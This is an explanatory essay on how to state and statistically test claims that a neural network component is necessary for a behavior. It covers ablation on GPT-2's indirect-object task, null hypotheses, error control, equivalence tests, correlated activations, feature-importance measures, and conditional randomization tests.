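# Testing whether a model component is necessary for a behavior

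## What a claim of necessity says and what would refute it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Many of its findings are claims of necessity, meaning that the network needs a particular part to do a particular task. Such a claim often leaves so much unspecified that no experimental result would count against it, even though it sounds easy to refute. The statistics that researchers report with it may also test a different claim.

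GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traces it to 26 heads. Three of them, called Name Mover heads, attend strongly to the name that should come next and copy it to the output. They are numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head). One could claim, for example, that head 9.9 is necessary for IOI.

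A component is any internal part of the network that a claim is about, such as a head, a single neuron, a connection between two parts, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It can also be a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers think is responsible for a task. An SAE is a dictionary of thousands of features, trained to rewrite a layer's activity using only a few of them at a time, and each entry in the dictionary is a latent. A component's activation is the value it takes on a given input. Ablation means overwriting that activation with a value that removes its information, such as zero or an average, and letting the rest of the network run.

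The last part of the claim is a behavior metric, a number that measures how well the network does the task. Wang and colleagues mostly used the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The claim about head 9.9 is now that ablating it lowers the logit difference on IOI prompts, but it still doesn't specify the size of the drop or the replacement value.

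### The demand for refutable claims

Before the IOI work, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive visualizations, and too rarely stated hypotheses that an experiment could contradict. They took one untestable hypothesis and revised it in steps. The first version states that feature-selective neurons (neurons that respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves) are the "foundation" of what a network does. It can't be tested because it is unclear what would be different if it were false. The next version predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but weak. The third adds a claim of necessity and a way to test it. If feature selectivity is necessary for the best test accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. The final version predicts that the drop grows with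 a neuron's selectivity, and contrasts this with a rival explanation, that networks rely on directions spread over many neurons.

The version with "necessary" in it can be refuted in principle, but this is hard in practice because it predicts a decrease of unspecified size. If an experiment finds no decrease, a defender can say it was too small to detect. Leavitt and Morcos also pointed out a limit that statistics can't fix. Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a part it learned with, but it can't show that a network had to develop such a part to learn the task.

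Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post, turned the demand into a procedure. The researcher writes an explanation of the behavior as a graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. If the explanation is right, certain activation swaps should not affect performance. For example, if a head matters only because it detects whether a sequence starts with an open parenthesis, the researcher can replace its activation with one from any other input that matches on that point. Activations for parts outside the explanation can come from any input. The algorithm makes all these swaps together and measures how much performance remains. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, the full hypothesis recovered 72% of the performance. For induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, a simple hypothesis recovered 35% and a revised one 86%.

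The post is useful for necessity because it defines "this part doesn't matter" precisely. The behavior may depend on the part having typical values, but not on which value goes with which input. The scores are harder to use. Redwood Research warned that the method can pass a false hypothesis, for instance when two features always occur together in the data, or when the swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others, since the score is an average. One author later said they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers.

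*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work as "weakly to moderately falsifiable" and asks for stable units, predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for failure. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They coded verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, so the count partly reflects loose wording.

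### Three null hypotheses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually a precise statement that there is no effect or relationship, and checks how badly the data fit it. Researchers use at least three null hypotheses for necessity. For an input drawn at random from the task, let Y be the behavior metric, Z_j the activation of component j, and Z_−j the activations of the other components.

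- (a) The marginal null: Y is independent of Z_j. The question is whether the activation helps at all in predicting the behavior.
- (b) The conditional null: Y is independent of Z_j given Z_−j. The question is whether the activation still helps someone who already knows the other activations.
- (c) The intervention null: setting Z_j to a replacement value z′ leaves the mean unchanged, or E[Y | do(Z_j = z′)] = E[Y], where "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets. The question is whether overwriting the activation changes the behavior on average.

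Recorded activations are enough to test the marginal and conditional nulls, but testing the intervention null requires an experiment. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which places recordings on a lower rung than experiments, and they hold that evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

The marginal, conditional and intervention nulls can differ in whether they hold for the same head. Suppose a toy network has two heads, A and B, that carry exactly the same name on every input, and the output layer reads only A. Both activations predict the behavior, so the marginal null is false for both heads. Neither activation adds information once the other is known, so the conditional null is true for both. Ablating A ruins the answer while ablating B changes nothing, so the intervention null is false only for A. The intervention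 null is the relevant one for a researcher asking which head the network needs.

The conditional null can also hold trivially. Every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below it, and *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about telling rival circuits apart, notes that this breaks the usual graphical rules for inferring independence. If Z_−j includes the layer that feeds component j, it fully determines Z_j, so the conditional null holds whatever the component does. The hypothesis should therefore specify which other activations Z_−j includes.

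The intervention null is the closest to the claim about head 9.9, but it concerns only the mean effect across inputs. An ablation that raises the metric on half the inputs and lowers it by the same amount on the other half would satisfy the null.

### What the error rates promise

The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test hold. A researcher who rejects the null whenever p is below 0.05 will reject a true null at most 5% of the time. Patra and Jha (2026) stress in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that this guarantee depends on a plan made in advance, and that it no longer holds if the researcher keeps adding data until p falls below 0.05.

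Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size is real. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the rule that the smallest effect a test detects with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual two-sided 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power.

These guarantees apply to a single test, and interpretability researchers seldom run only one. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents that have no effect on IOI, and a researcher tests each at the 0.05 significance level. About 500 will come out significant. If the SAE also has 200 latents that do affect IOI, and the test detects 160 of them, the researcher will report about 660 latents, and about three quarters of them will be false positives.

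The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of reporting at least one false positive. With 20 independent tests of true nulls at 0.05, it is about 64%, and with 10,000, a false positive is practically certain. The Bonferroni correction controls the FWER by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so 10,000 tests require p below 0.000005, which greatly reduces power. The false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the components reported, is a more lenient target. To control it at level α over m tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and reports the k components with the smallest p-values. Patra and Jha note that the standard version needs tests that are independent or positively related; stricter versions work under any dependence.

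FDR control suits a screen of thousands of latents for follow-up experiments, where a few false positives do little harm. FWER control makes more sense when a single false positive in a list of heads would invalidate the argument. Both methods limit false rejections only for the null hypothesis the researcher tested. Controlling FDR at 5% for the marginal null therefore doesn't limit the rate of false claims about ablations, and it doesn't show that any of the effects are large.

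### Why a non-significant ablation refutes nothing

Rejecting the intervention null supports only the conclusion that the component contributes something to the average under this replacement value. If the test fails to reject the null, the effect may be absent, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

Suppose a researcher decides beforehand to call a head necessary only if ablating it lowers the logit difference by at least 0.36, a tenth of the model's average. On 50 prompts, ablation lowers it by 0.25 on average, with a standard error of 0.28. The p-value is about 0.37, but this result doesn't refute the claim that the head is necessary, because the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.71 and so includes drops about twice the threshold. By the 2.8 rule, the experiment had 80% power only for drops of about 0.78 or more.

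The researcher repeats the experiment with 5,000 prompts and finds a mean drop of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.028, which gives a p-value of about 0.0004. The head almost certainly contributes something, but the claim of necessity fails because the 90% interval, 0.05 to 0.15, is well below 0.36.

Researchers can do this with an equivalence test, in which they try to reject the null hypothesis that the effect is at least as large as some margin, rather than the usual null hypothesis of no effect. The standard form uses two one-sided tests, one against each end of the band from minus the margin to plus the margin. At the 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the band. Strictly, refuting necessity requires only the test against the upper end, because a component whose removal improves the behavior is not necessary for it either. For example, Wang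 and colleagues found that overwriting the direct contribution of heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the output raised the logit difference. To support necessity, the researcher would run a minimum-effect test and show that the drop exceeds the margin of 0.36. If the interval straddles 0.36, the result neither supports nor refutes necessity.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) concludes that neurons selected for detecting machine-written text are "not individually necessary". The experiment replaced these neurons with their mean values and measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that reads all 9,216 neurons. Accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of six text generators, compared with 0.00 to 0.06 for random neurons, and by 1.06 points for the sixth. For these five, the drops are so small that the conclusion may well be right for this classifier,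 and an equivalence test with a margin of, say, half a percentage point might have supported it. But the paper argues only that the drops lie within noise, which could also be true in a badly underpowered experiment.

Some work in the field already uses equivalence tests. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used one across 10 models to check that two kinds of probe (small classifiers that read activations) performed within 0.03 of each other. The margin has to be set before seeing the data, though. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* took its margins from the data, and rightly calls them exclusion bounds, because they rule out effects above a certain size without showing that smaller ones are negligible.

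### Every input, or the average input

The textbook definition of necessity is much stronger than a drop in a mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary when removing it makes the behavior disappear. If that means on every input, one prompt on which the model still answers "Mary" refutes the claim, and no p-value is needed. Strict necessity is probably false of most components in a large network. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. This result refutes both strict necessity for the whole group and the weaker claim that the group accounts for a tenth of the average logit difference.

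An average effect is a more realistic target, but the same average can come from very different effects on individual prompts. A mean drop of 0.36 could be a drop of 0.36 on every prompt, which would change hardly any answers, or the complete loss of a 3.56 lead on one prompt in ten. The share of prompts on which the answer changes is therefore worth reporting with the mean.

Joshi and colleagues go further and treat necessity as a claim that, for a particular input, the output would have been different without the component. They hold that such a counterfactual needs a structural model of what stays fixed. That seems too strict for a deterministic network, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the component and compare the outputs, whereas a patient can't receive both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. The researcher still has to choose what value to substitute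 for the component's output.

On a weaker reading of necessity, a head matters only once certain other heads are gone. Wang and colleagues used this reading in their minimality criterion. For each head in the circuit, they looked for a set of other heads such that, with that set already removed, removing the head as well noticeably changes the logit difference. Every head passed at a threshold of 1% of the original logit difference. One such set is enough to support the claim for a head, but refuting it would mean checking every subset of the other 25 heads, over 33 million in all. This is one reason why later work, such as *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made minimality a statistical test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes the same imbalance for circuits in general. One example is enough to show that some small circuit suffices for a behavior, but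 showing that no smaller one does requires ruling out every smaller circuit, and the total work is the sum of the work for each.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is sufficient for a behavior if the behavior occurs when only that component carries the relevant information. Researchers test necessity by corrupting the component in a normal run, and sufficiency by restoring it in a corrupted run.

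Wang and colleagues give a simple case in which necessity and sufficiency differ. If a network runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds when either one does, each circuit is sufficient but neither is necessary. If success requires both, each is necessary but not sufficient on its own. This is why *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that redundancy can make a feature dispensable under ablation even though the network uses it. Restoration can also mislead, because a transplanted activation can change the answer through a route that the network did not use before the intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the absence of such dormant routes among the assumptions behind these experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suitably limits its claims, saying that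 ablation suggests necessity "on a distribution" and that steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, suggests sufficiency "in a context".

Even strong evidence that a component is necessary doesn't establish what it does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ablated five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on questions that add or subtract clock times. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's own activation on the question text reversed 82% of the damage. Quirke also moved the heads' state from an addition question into a subtraction question. The addition answer gained 1.209, but it gained 1.338 in a control where the state came from another subtraction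 question. The heads carried something broad about the prompt that the model needed, but the experiment gave no sign that they told it which operation to perform.

### What to fix before the ablation

For a claim of necessity to be refutable, researchers need to specify the inputs, the metric, the replacement value and the smallest effect that counts before they run the experiment. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that registering a numerical threshold beforehand prevents anyone from quietly replacing a claim that misses it with a weaker one that passes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) likewise calls for setting a small tolerance in advance when testing whether a circuit preserves a behavior.

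Effects depend on the inputs. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the right name, GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 1.23, and it ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of prompts. A drop of 0.36 is a much larger share of 1.23 than of 3.56. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, and prompts from one template resemble each other, so 5,000 of them may hold far less information than 5,000 independent sentences. The standard error should account for this similarity.

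The choice of metric can change the result just as much. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI is 79.7%, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the prompts or the scoring.

Researchers use at least five kinds of replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists them: zero, a mean, a value from another input, a constant tuned to minimize the model's loss, and noise. Wang and colleagues used the mean over prompts with three unrelated names, in which no name is the right answer. This removes the information about who should get the drink but keeps the grammar.

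The smallest effect that counts as necessity is the hardest thing to choose, and no formula determines it. The minimality criterion's 1% is enough to show that a head has some effect, but few readers would take "necessary" to mean so little. A researcher who picks head 9.9 because it had one of the largest effects among 144 heads will probably overestimate that effect, so the test needs fresh prompts.

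A fully specified claim might be that, on new prompts from the 15 IOI templates, replacing the output of head 9.9 at the last word with its mean over three-name prompts of the same template lowers the average logit difference by at least 0.36. A one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on this decrease that is below 0.36 refutes the claim.

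## How correlated activations separate marginal from conditional importance

An ablation test like the one for head 9.9 needs a candidate component. Researchers often find candidates by recording activations on many inputs and picking the components whose values vary most with the behavior. This tests the marginal null, and it works reasonably well when activations are independent. Activations in a trained network are rarely independent, because components process the same text and feed into each other. Three cases small enough to work out by hand show how this method fails when activations are correlated.

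In each case, Z1 and Z2 are the activations of two components and Y is the behavior metric. In the first two cases, both activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y also includes independent noise with variance 1, which represents everything else that affects the metric.

### A bystander, and what it costs to rule it out

Suppose the activations of two components, Z1 and Z2, have a correlation of 0.95, and Y = Z1 + noise, so Z2 has no effect on Y. If Z1 correlates with Y at 0.71, then Z2 correlates with Y at 0.95 × 0.71, or about 0.67. On 30 inputs, a correlation of 0.67 has a p-value of about 0.00005, which would survive a Bonferroni correction over all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In roughly one in five samples of 30 inputs, Z2 correlates with Y more strongly than Z1 does.

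Collecting more data corrects the ranking, but the test will still reject the marginal null for Z2. That rejection is correct, because the marginal null is false for Z2. A researcher who reads it as evidence that the network uses Z2 is mistaken. The conditional null is true for Z2, because knowing Z2 doesn't help to predict Y among inputs with the same Z1.

Some marginal measures are even more prone to this. In *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Watson and Wright (2019) define the marginal null hypothesis as a variable's independence from Y and the other variables taken together. A component unrelated to Y therefore violates the null if it is correlated with other components. They note that this is why marginal measures tend to favor correlated predictors.

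Conditioning on Z2 makes Z1's coefficient harder to estimate. Once Z2 is known, only 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 of Z1's variance is left, and a regression has to estimate the coefficient from that remainder. The coefficient's standard error is the noise's standard deviation divided by √(0.0975n), where n is the number of inputs, so the same precision takes about ten times as much data as it would if Z1 and Z2 were independent. If the true coefficient were 0.2 instead of 1, then by the 2.8 rule, detecting it with 80% power would take about 200 inputs if Z1 and Z2 were independent, about 2,000 if their correlation were 0.95, and almost 10,000 if it were 0.99. With 500 inputs and a correlation of 0.95, the conditional test has 80% power only for coefficients of 0.4 or more.

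### Duplicates and exclusive-or

Now let the two activations be identical, Z1 = Z2, and let Y = Z1 + Z2 + noise. Each has a correlation of 0.89 with Y, but the conditional null is true for both, as it was for the toy network's two identical heads. A procedure that tests this null for one component at a time will report neither, although together they account for 80% of the variance in Y.

If Z1 and Z2 are always equal, no amount of recorded data can determine how much each contributes to Y. The equations Y = Z1 + Z2, Y = 2Z1 and Y = 2Z2 all produce the same recordings, and only an experiment that sets Z1 and Z2 to different values can distinguish them. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) similarly considers an infinitely long confidence interval appropriate for one variable among perfect copies.

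A component can also have conditional importance without marginal importance, as in exclusive-or. Let Z1 and Z2 be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Y is 1 half the time whatever Z1 is, so Z1 has no marginal importance, and neither does Z2. But given Z2, Z1 determines Y. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, used examples of this kind to warn that a variable can be useless alone but useful with others. A marginal screen would discard both components however many inputs it used. Screening pairs would find them, but 10,000 latents form about 50 million pairs.

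A conditional test can detect an exclusive-or effect only if its model can represent one. In a linear regression of Y on Z1 and Z2, both coefficients are zero, so the researcher has to add the product of Z1 and Z2, or fit a more flexible model, to see the effect. A particular test can therefore have no power even when the conditional null is false.

A marginal screen can therefore select components that don't affect the behavior and miss components that the behavior depends on. A good conditional test avoids both errors, but it can fail to select any member of a redundant group, even when the group's members carry most of the signal.

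### Testing groups

Testing duplicates as a unit solves this problem. The null hypothesis is then that Y is independent of the pair (Z1, Z2) given all other activations. This hypothesis is false in the duplicate case, and a test will easily reject it. Watson and Wright designed their method to test sets of variables as well as single ones.

Removing components as a group also helps when they are imperfect copies of each other. If Z1 and Z2 have a correlation of 0.95 and Y = Z1 + Z2 + noise, removing either one from the best prediction of Y raises the mean squared error by 0.0975, and removing both raises it by 3.9. The two individual effects add up to 5% of the joint effect, so summing them would underestimate the group's importance by a factor of 20.

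Rejecting a group null supports the claim that at least one member adds information, without identifying which. This says less about each component, but for duplicates it is the strongest claim that recordings can support. The researcher should form the groups before looking at Y, for instance by clustering components with highly correlated activations, because the error rate no longer holds if they try groupings until one is significant. Very large groups are safe but uninformative, since a group containing every head in a layer, for example, will nearly always matter.

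Highly correlated components aren't necessarily interchangeable, either. LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* gives an example of two variables that are strongly correlated within each of two classes but separate the classes much better together than either does alone. After a group test, it is still worth testing the members individually, taking the power calculation into account.

### What three importance measures estimate

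A test gives a yes or no, but researchers usually also want to measure how much a component matters. Permutation importance, leave-one-covariate-out and decorrelated importance are common or proposed measures, and they estimate different quantities when activations are correlated. The table gives their exact values in the small cases, using squared error and assuming the researcher knows the true function linking the activations to Y.

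| Component | Permutation | Leave-one-covariate-out | Decorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1, with a bystander at correlation 0.95 | 2 | 0.0975 | 1 |
| The bystander | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two duplicates | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One exclusive-or component | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

**Permutation importance** comes from Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests, which are models that average the predictions of many decision trees. The researcher trains a model to predict Y, shuffles one variable's values across the inputs, and measures how much the model's error grows. The method is popular because it needs no retraining and so takes little compute. The values in the permutation column are twice those in the decorrelated column because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice the variance.

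The bystander's importance score is guaranteed to be zero only for the true function. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) showed that a fitted model can give it a nonzero score. Shuffling one of two correlated variables creates combinations that hardly ever occur in the data. If the variables are pregnancy and gender, for example, the score depends on what the model predicts for pregnant men. A flexible model has no such cases in its training data, so it has to extrapolate.

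Their simplest simulation is almost the bystander case. The outcome was x1 plus a little noise, x2 was irrelevant but correlated with x1 at 0.9, and they trained random forests on 200 points. Near the data, the forests' predictions correctly depended only on x1. Away from the data, each tree's prediction came from whichever distant cluster of points its splits happened to reach, so the predictions also varied with x2, and x2 received importance. The problem with neural networks was that their predictions in the empty regions varied a lot from one training run to the next.

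In a larger simulation with ten variables and 2,000 observations, two variables correlated at 0.9 ranked above three independent ones with the same coefficients, and often above one with a coefficient 20% larger. Linear models ranked all of them correctly, because they extrapolate well when the true relationship is linear. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the final version of the paper, concludes that measuring variable importance requires at least one more model.

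*Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, a 2013 paper, seems to contradict this. It derives that permutation importance falls as variables become more correlated, and falls faster in larger groups. But Hooker and Mentch fix the coefficients and look at errors in the fitted model, while the 2013 derivation fixes each variable's covariance with the outcome and uses the true function. If two variables each have a covariance of 0.9 with the outcome and correlate with each other at 0.95, each has a coefficient of only 0.9/1.95 = 0.46 and a permutation importance of 0.43. An independent variable with a covariance of just 0.5 ranks above both, with an importance of 0.50. So the importance of correlated variables can come out too high or too low, depending on the model and on what the researcher counts as the correct value.

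More recent work mostly tries to detect or avoid the extrapolation. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, develop a test that flags permutation scores when extrapolation makes them unreliable. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose alternatives, including knockoffs, which are synthetic copies that preserve the correlations between variables.

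The criticism applies to a model fitted to recorded activations. If the researcher instead shuffles a component's activation inside the network and lets the network run, the measured response is exact because no fitted model is involved. But shuffling can create combinations of activations that the network may never produce by itself, which is one reason the choice of replacement value matters so much in ablation.

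**Leave-one-covariate-out**, or LOCO, trains one model with the component's activation and another without it, and compares their errors. Both models make predictions only where there are data. In the notation of the previous section, LOCO is

E[(Y − E[Y | Z_−j])²] − E[(Y − E[Y | Z_j, Z_−j])²].

This is the natural effect size to report with a conditional test, because it is zero whenever the conditional null holds. For a variable with coefficient β in a linear model, it equals β² times the variance that the other variables leave unexplained, which gives the 0.0975 in the table. Hooker and Mentch showed that for linear models, redrawing the variable from its distribution given the others and shuffling it before retraining both give scores proportional to this quantity. All of these methods avoid extrapolation, and they give correlated variables low scores even when their coefficients are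 large.

Their real-data example, which predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables, is harder to interpret than they suggest. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low once they retrained the model. Permutation may have overstated temperature's importance. But the data also record how warm the air feels, which nearly duplicates temperature, so one would expect a low score after retraining even if temperature matters a great deal. They recommend removing pairs of variables together and retraining as the most reliable check they know of, and say that none of the paper's one-variable measures can recover the joint importance.

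Retraining the model for every component takes a lot of compute, and one shortcut is to remove the variable from the trained model without retraining. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, a 2024 paper, compared this shortcut with the exact LOCO value on simulated data. For both neural networks and boosted trees, the shortcut overstated importance by more as the correlation grew. In the bystander case, replacing Z1 by its mean in the true function raises the error by 1, about ten times the LOCO value. An ablation also removes a component without retraining the network, so we shouldn't expect its effect to agree with a LOCO score computed from the same network's activations, because the two measure different things.

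LOCO also has a statistical problem near zero, which is where it matters most for refuting importance. Because LOCO is a squared quantity, its estimate behaves differently at zero than far from it, and the usual confidence intervals fail in between. Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the interval by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. The wider interval is valid but conservative, so an equivalence test based on it needs more data to show that a component's contribution is negligible.

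Verdinelli and Wasserman call LOCO's dependence on correlation a bias. To address the low scores it produces, they define **decorrelated importance** as the value LOCO would have if the component were independent of the other components, with its own distribution and the joint distribution of the others unchanged. For Z1 in the bystander case, this value is 1, the square of its coefficient, whatever the correlation.

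The new quantity depends on what Y would be for combinations of activations that the data don't contain, so its definition again requires extrapolation. In four simulated examples with 10,000 observations each, confidence intervals based on random forests contained the true value in 75%, 0%, 21% and 5% of runs. When Verdinelli and Wasserman assumed that Y is linear in the variable of interest, apart from interactions with the others, and estimated the rest of the function with additive models, these rates rose to between 85% and 98%. They acknowledge that no method did uniformly well.

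They also tried discarding the variables that correlate strongly with the one under study before computing LOCO, but the results were disappointing. The bystander case shows one reason, since discarding Z1 raises the bystander's score from 0 to 0.90.

Whether correlation is a bias depends on the question. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that the requirement to remove it isn't always appropriate and rests on a subjective view of what importance should capture. Someone choosing which activations to monitor has no use for a second copy of the same signal, so LOCO's low score is right for them. The decorrelated version is closer to what a claim of necessity needs, since it estimates the effect of varying the component by itself. But a researcher with access to the network can set the activation and observe the effect, which is usually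 better than inferring it from recordings.

### "Reasoning" latents that respond to surface words

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and several groups have looked for SAE latents responsible for this. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov et al., 2026) reported that amplifying such latents raised performance on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. A common way to find candidates is to run the model on reasoning text and on ordinary text, then keep the latents whose activations differ most. This is a marginal test with the type of text as Y. The obvious bystanders are latents that detect words like "wait" or "let's", which are frequent in written-out reasoning.

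Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, checked how often this happens using 1,000 passages from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from general web text, each up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. For each latent, they took the highest activation in each passage and compared the two sets using Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. They kept the 100 latents with the largest d, and each also had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold of 0.01. The selection therefore had strict error control, but only for the marginal null.

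They then tested whether words alone could activate these latents. For each latent, they took the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning text and inserted a few, typically three, into ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of inserting them and kept the strongest effect. Across 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of the candidates showed at least a small increase in activation (d of 0.2 or more). Including three more models and two other ranking methods widens the range to 43–96%. When the 14 main combinations are pooled, 74% of the candidates responded, 44% of them with a large effect (0.8 or more) and 18% with only a small one.

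Taking the best of eight attempts inflates the effects somewhat, but it can't explain the result. With 500 passages on each side, a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors, and chance alone would rarely produce it even in eight tries. The lack of a comparison group is more serious. The study reports no control with random latents, and since the inserted tokens were the ones that already activated each latent most, latents with nothing to do with reasoning might respond just as often. *(The percentages show that most candidates are sensitive to words, but not that they are unusually so.)*

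For latents that didn't respond, Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. It generated a hypothesis about the pattern a latent detects, wrote non-reasoning text with that pattern, and paraphrased reasoning text to avoid it. One latent that was active on step-by-step arithmetic was also active on instructions for ironing shirt collars separately. None of the 248 latents examined qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, but the standard was very strict. The search could run for up to ten rounds with new examples in each, and few latents for any concept would pass a search this thorough.

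A result in the appendix may be the most informative. When the researchers repeated the selection with a second reasoning dataset, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents in a given layer were the same. If the latents tracked reasoning in general, the overlap should have been much larger.

The study gives little evidence about whether the model needs these latents. Ma and colleagues amplified three of them one at a time in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, which understates the first two. But forcing a latent far above its normal range can damage a model that never relied on it, and they didn't try removing the latents. They also limit their conclusions to single latents chosen by contrast. They leave open that a latent could respond to both a cue word and some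 aspect of reasoning, or that the relevant information is spread over many latents. If only the combination of latents carries the information, as in exclusive-or, ranking them individually would never find it.

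## How conditional randomization tests and knockoffs work

To extend the strict error control of Ma and colleagues from the marginal null to the conditional null, we need a p-value for each component that takes all the others into account. A common permutation test doesn't work here. It shuffles a component's activation across inputs many times and checks whether the real values track the behavior better than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also destroys the component's correlation with the other components, so even a bystander will easily track the behavior better than its shuffled versions.

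Textbook regression formulas aren't a safe substitute because they can produce too many false positives. In *Panning for Gold* (2016), Candès, Fan and colleagues simulated logistic regression, the usual model for a right-or-wrong outcome, with 200 variables and 500 observations. The standard p-value for an irrelevant variable fell below 0.05 in 17–19% of runs and below 0.001 in about 2%. Increasing both the variables and the observations tenfold didn't help.

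The conditional randomization test (CRT) and model-X knockoffs use synthetic activations that stay correlated with the rest of the network, instead of shuffled ones. The CRT gives a p-value for one component at a time, while knockoffs select from all the components at once.

### Redrawing one activation

The CRT has four steps:

1. Model the distribution of Z_j given Z_−j.
2. Choose a statistic T that measures how strongly Z_j is related to Y, such as the size of its coefficient in a regression on all the activations, and compute it on the real data.
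3. For each input, draw a new value of Z_j from the model, using that input's Z_−j but not its Y. The result is a copy of the dataset in which only component j has changed. Recompute T on the copy.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are B copies, and set p = (1 + number of copies with T at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

This p-value is valid because, under the conditional null, the real Z_j and its copies are exchangeable given Z_−j and Y, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. If the null is true, Y adds no information about Z_j once Z_−j is known, so the real Z_j has the same distribution given both Z_−j and Y as it has given Z_−j alone. The copies are drawn from this same distribution, so given Z_−j and Y, the real values and their B copies are B + 1 independent draws from one distribution. The real T is therefore equally likely to take any rank among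 the B + 1 values, and the probability that p is at most α is at most α. Ties can only make p larger, so the bound still holds. The 1 in the numerator counts the real dataset, and without it p could be zero.

This argument holds for any choice of T. In the bystander case from the previous section, suppose T is the plain correlation with Y. The bystander, Z2, has a correlation of 0.67 with Y, and so do its redrawn copies, because they keep Z2's relationship with Z1. The test therefore rejects only at its nominal rate. Z1 has a correlation of 0.71 with Y and its copies only 0.64, so the test will detect Z1 with enough inputs. Even a marginal statistic gives a valid conditional test if the copies come from the right distribution, although a better statistic gives more power.

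The CRT requires the distribution of Z_j given Z_−j but assumes nothing about how Y depends on the activations. Candès and colleagues call this approach "model-X". It reverses the usual practice in regression, which is to model Y without modeling the explanatory variables. It works best when data on the explanatory variables are plentiful. A researcher studying a network can usually generate more inputs from the same source and record the activations, but activations on general web text wouldn't be suitable for a test on IOI prompts. The proof also assumes independent inputs. If prompts from one template share something that Z_−j doesn't capture, copies of Z_j drawn separately for each prompt won't reflect it, and the p-value may be too small.

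The main practical problem is computation. The smallest p-value that B copies can produce is 1/(B + 1). A Bonferroni correction at 0.05 over 10,000 latents requires a p-value of at most 0.000005, which takes about 200,000 copies per latent, or two billion values of T in all. This is infeasible if each T requires fitting a large regression.

### Cheaper versions

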